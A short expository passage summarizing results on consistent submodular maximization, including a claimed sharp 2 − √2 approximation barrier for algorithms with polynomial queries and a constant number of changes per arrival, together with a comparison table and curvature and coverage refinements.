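*The Cost of Consistency* (2024) showed that no algorithm can guarantee more than 2/3 of the optimum with a constant number of changes per arrival, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees about 0.51. In *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization*, Fu, Zhang and Tao (2026) showed that the exact limit is 2 − √2, or about 0.586, for algorithms that also make only polynomially many queries about the objective, and gave an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to it. To guarantee any fixed amount more,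 an algorithm must either make exponentially many queries or change a number of items proportional to k after a single arrival.

| Queries | Changes per arrival | Best guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Unlimited | 0.632 |
| Unlimited | Constant | 0.667 |
| Polynomial | Constant | 0.586 |

The proof builds an instance in which one late arrival makes many of the current items redundant. Before that arrival, polynomially many queries almost certainly can't reveal which items will stay valuable. After it, even unlimited queries don't help, because the algorithm can't replace enough items. The result holds even with unlimited computing time, so it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

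The loss from limiting changes is smaller when items overlap less. With a curvature of 1/2, the best ratio is 0.793 with a constant number of changes and 0.816 without that limit. For coverage problems such as placing sensors, Fu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm whose ratio can be made as close to 0.632 as we like with only a constant number of changes per arrival.
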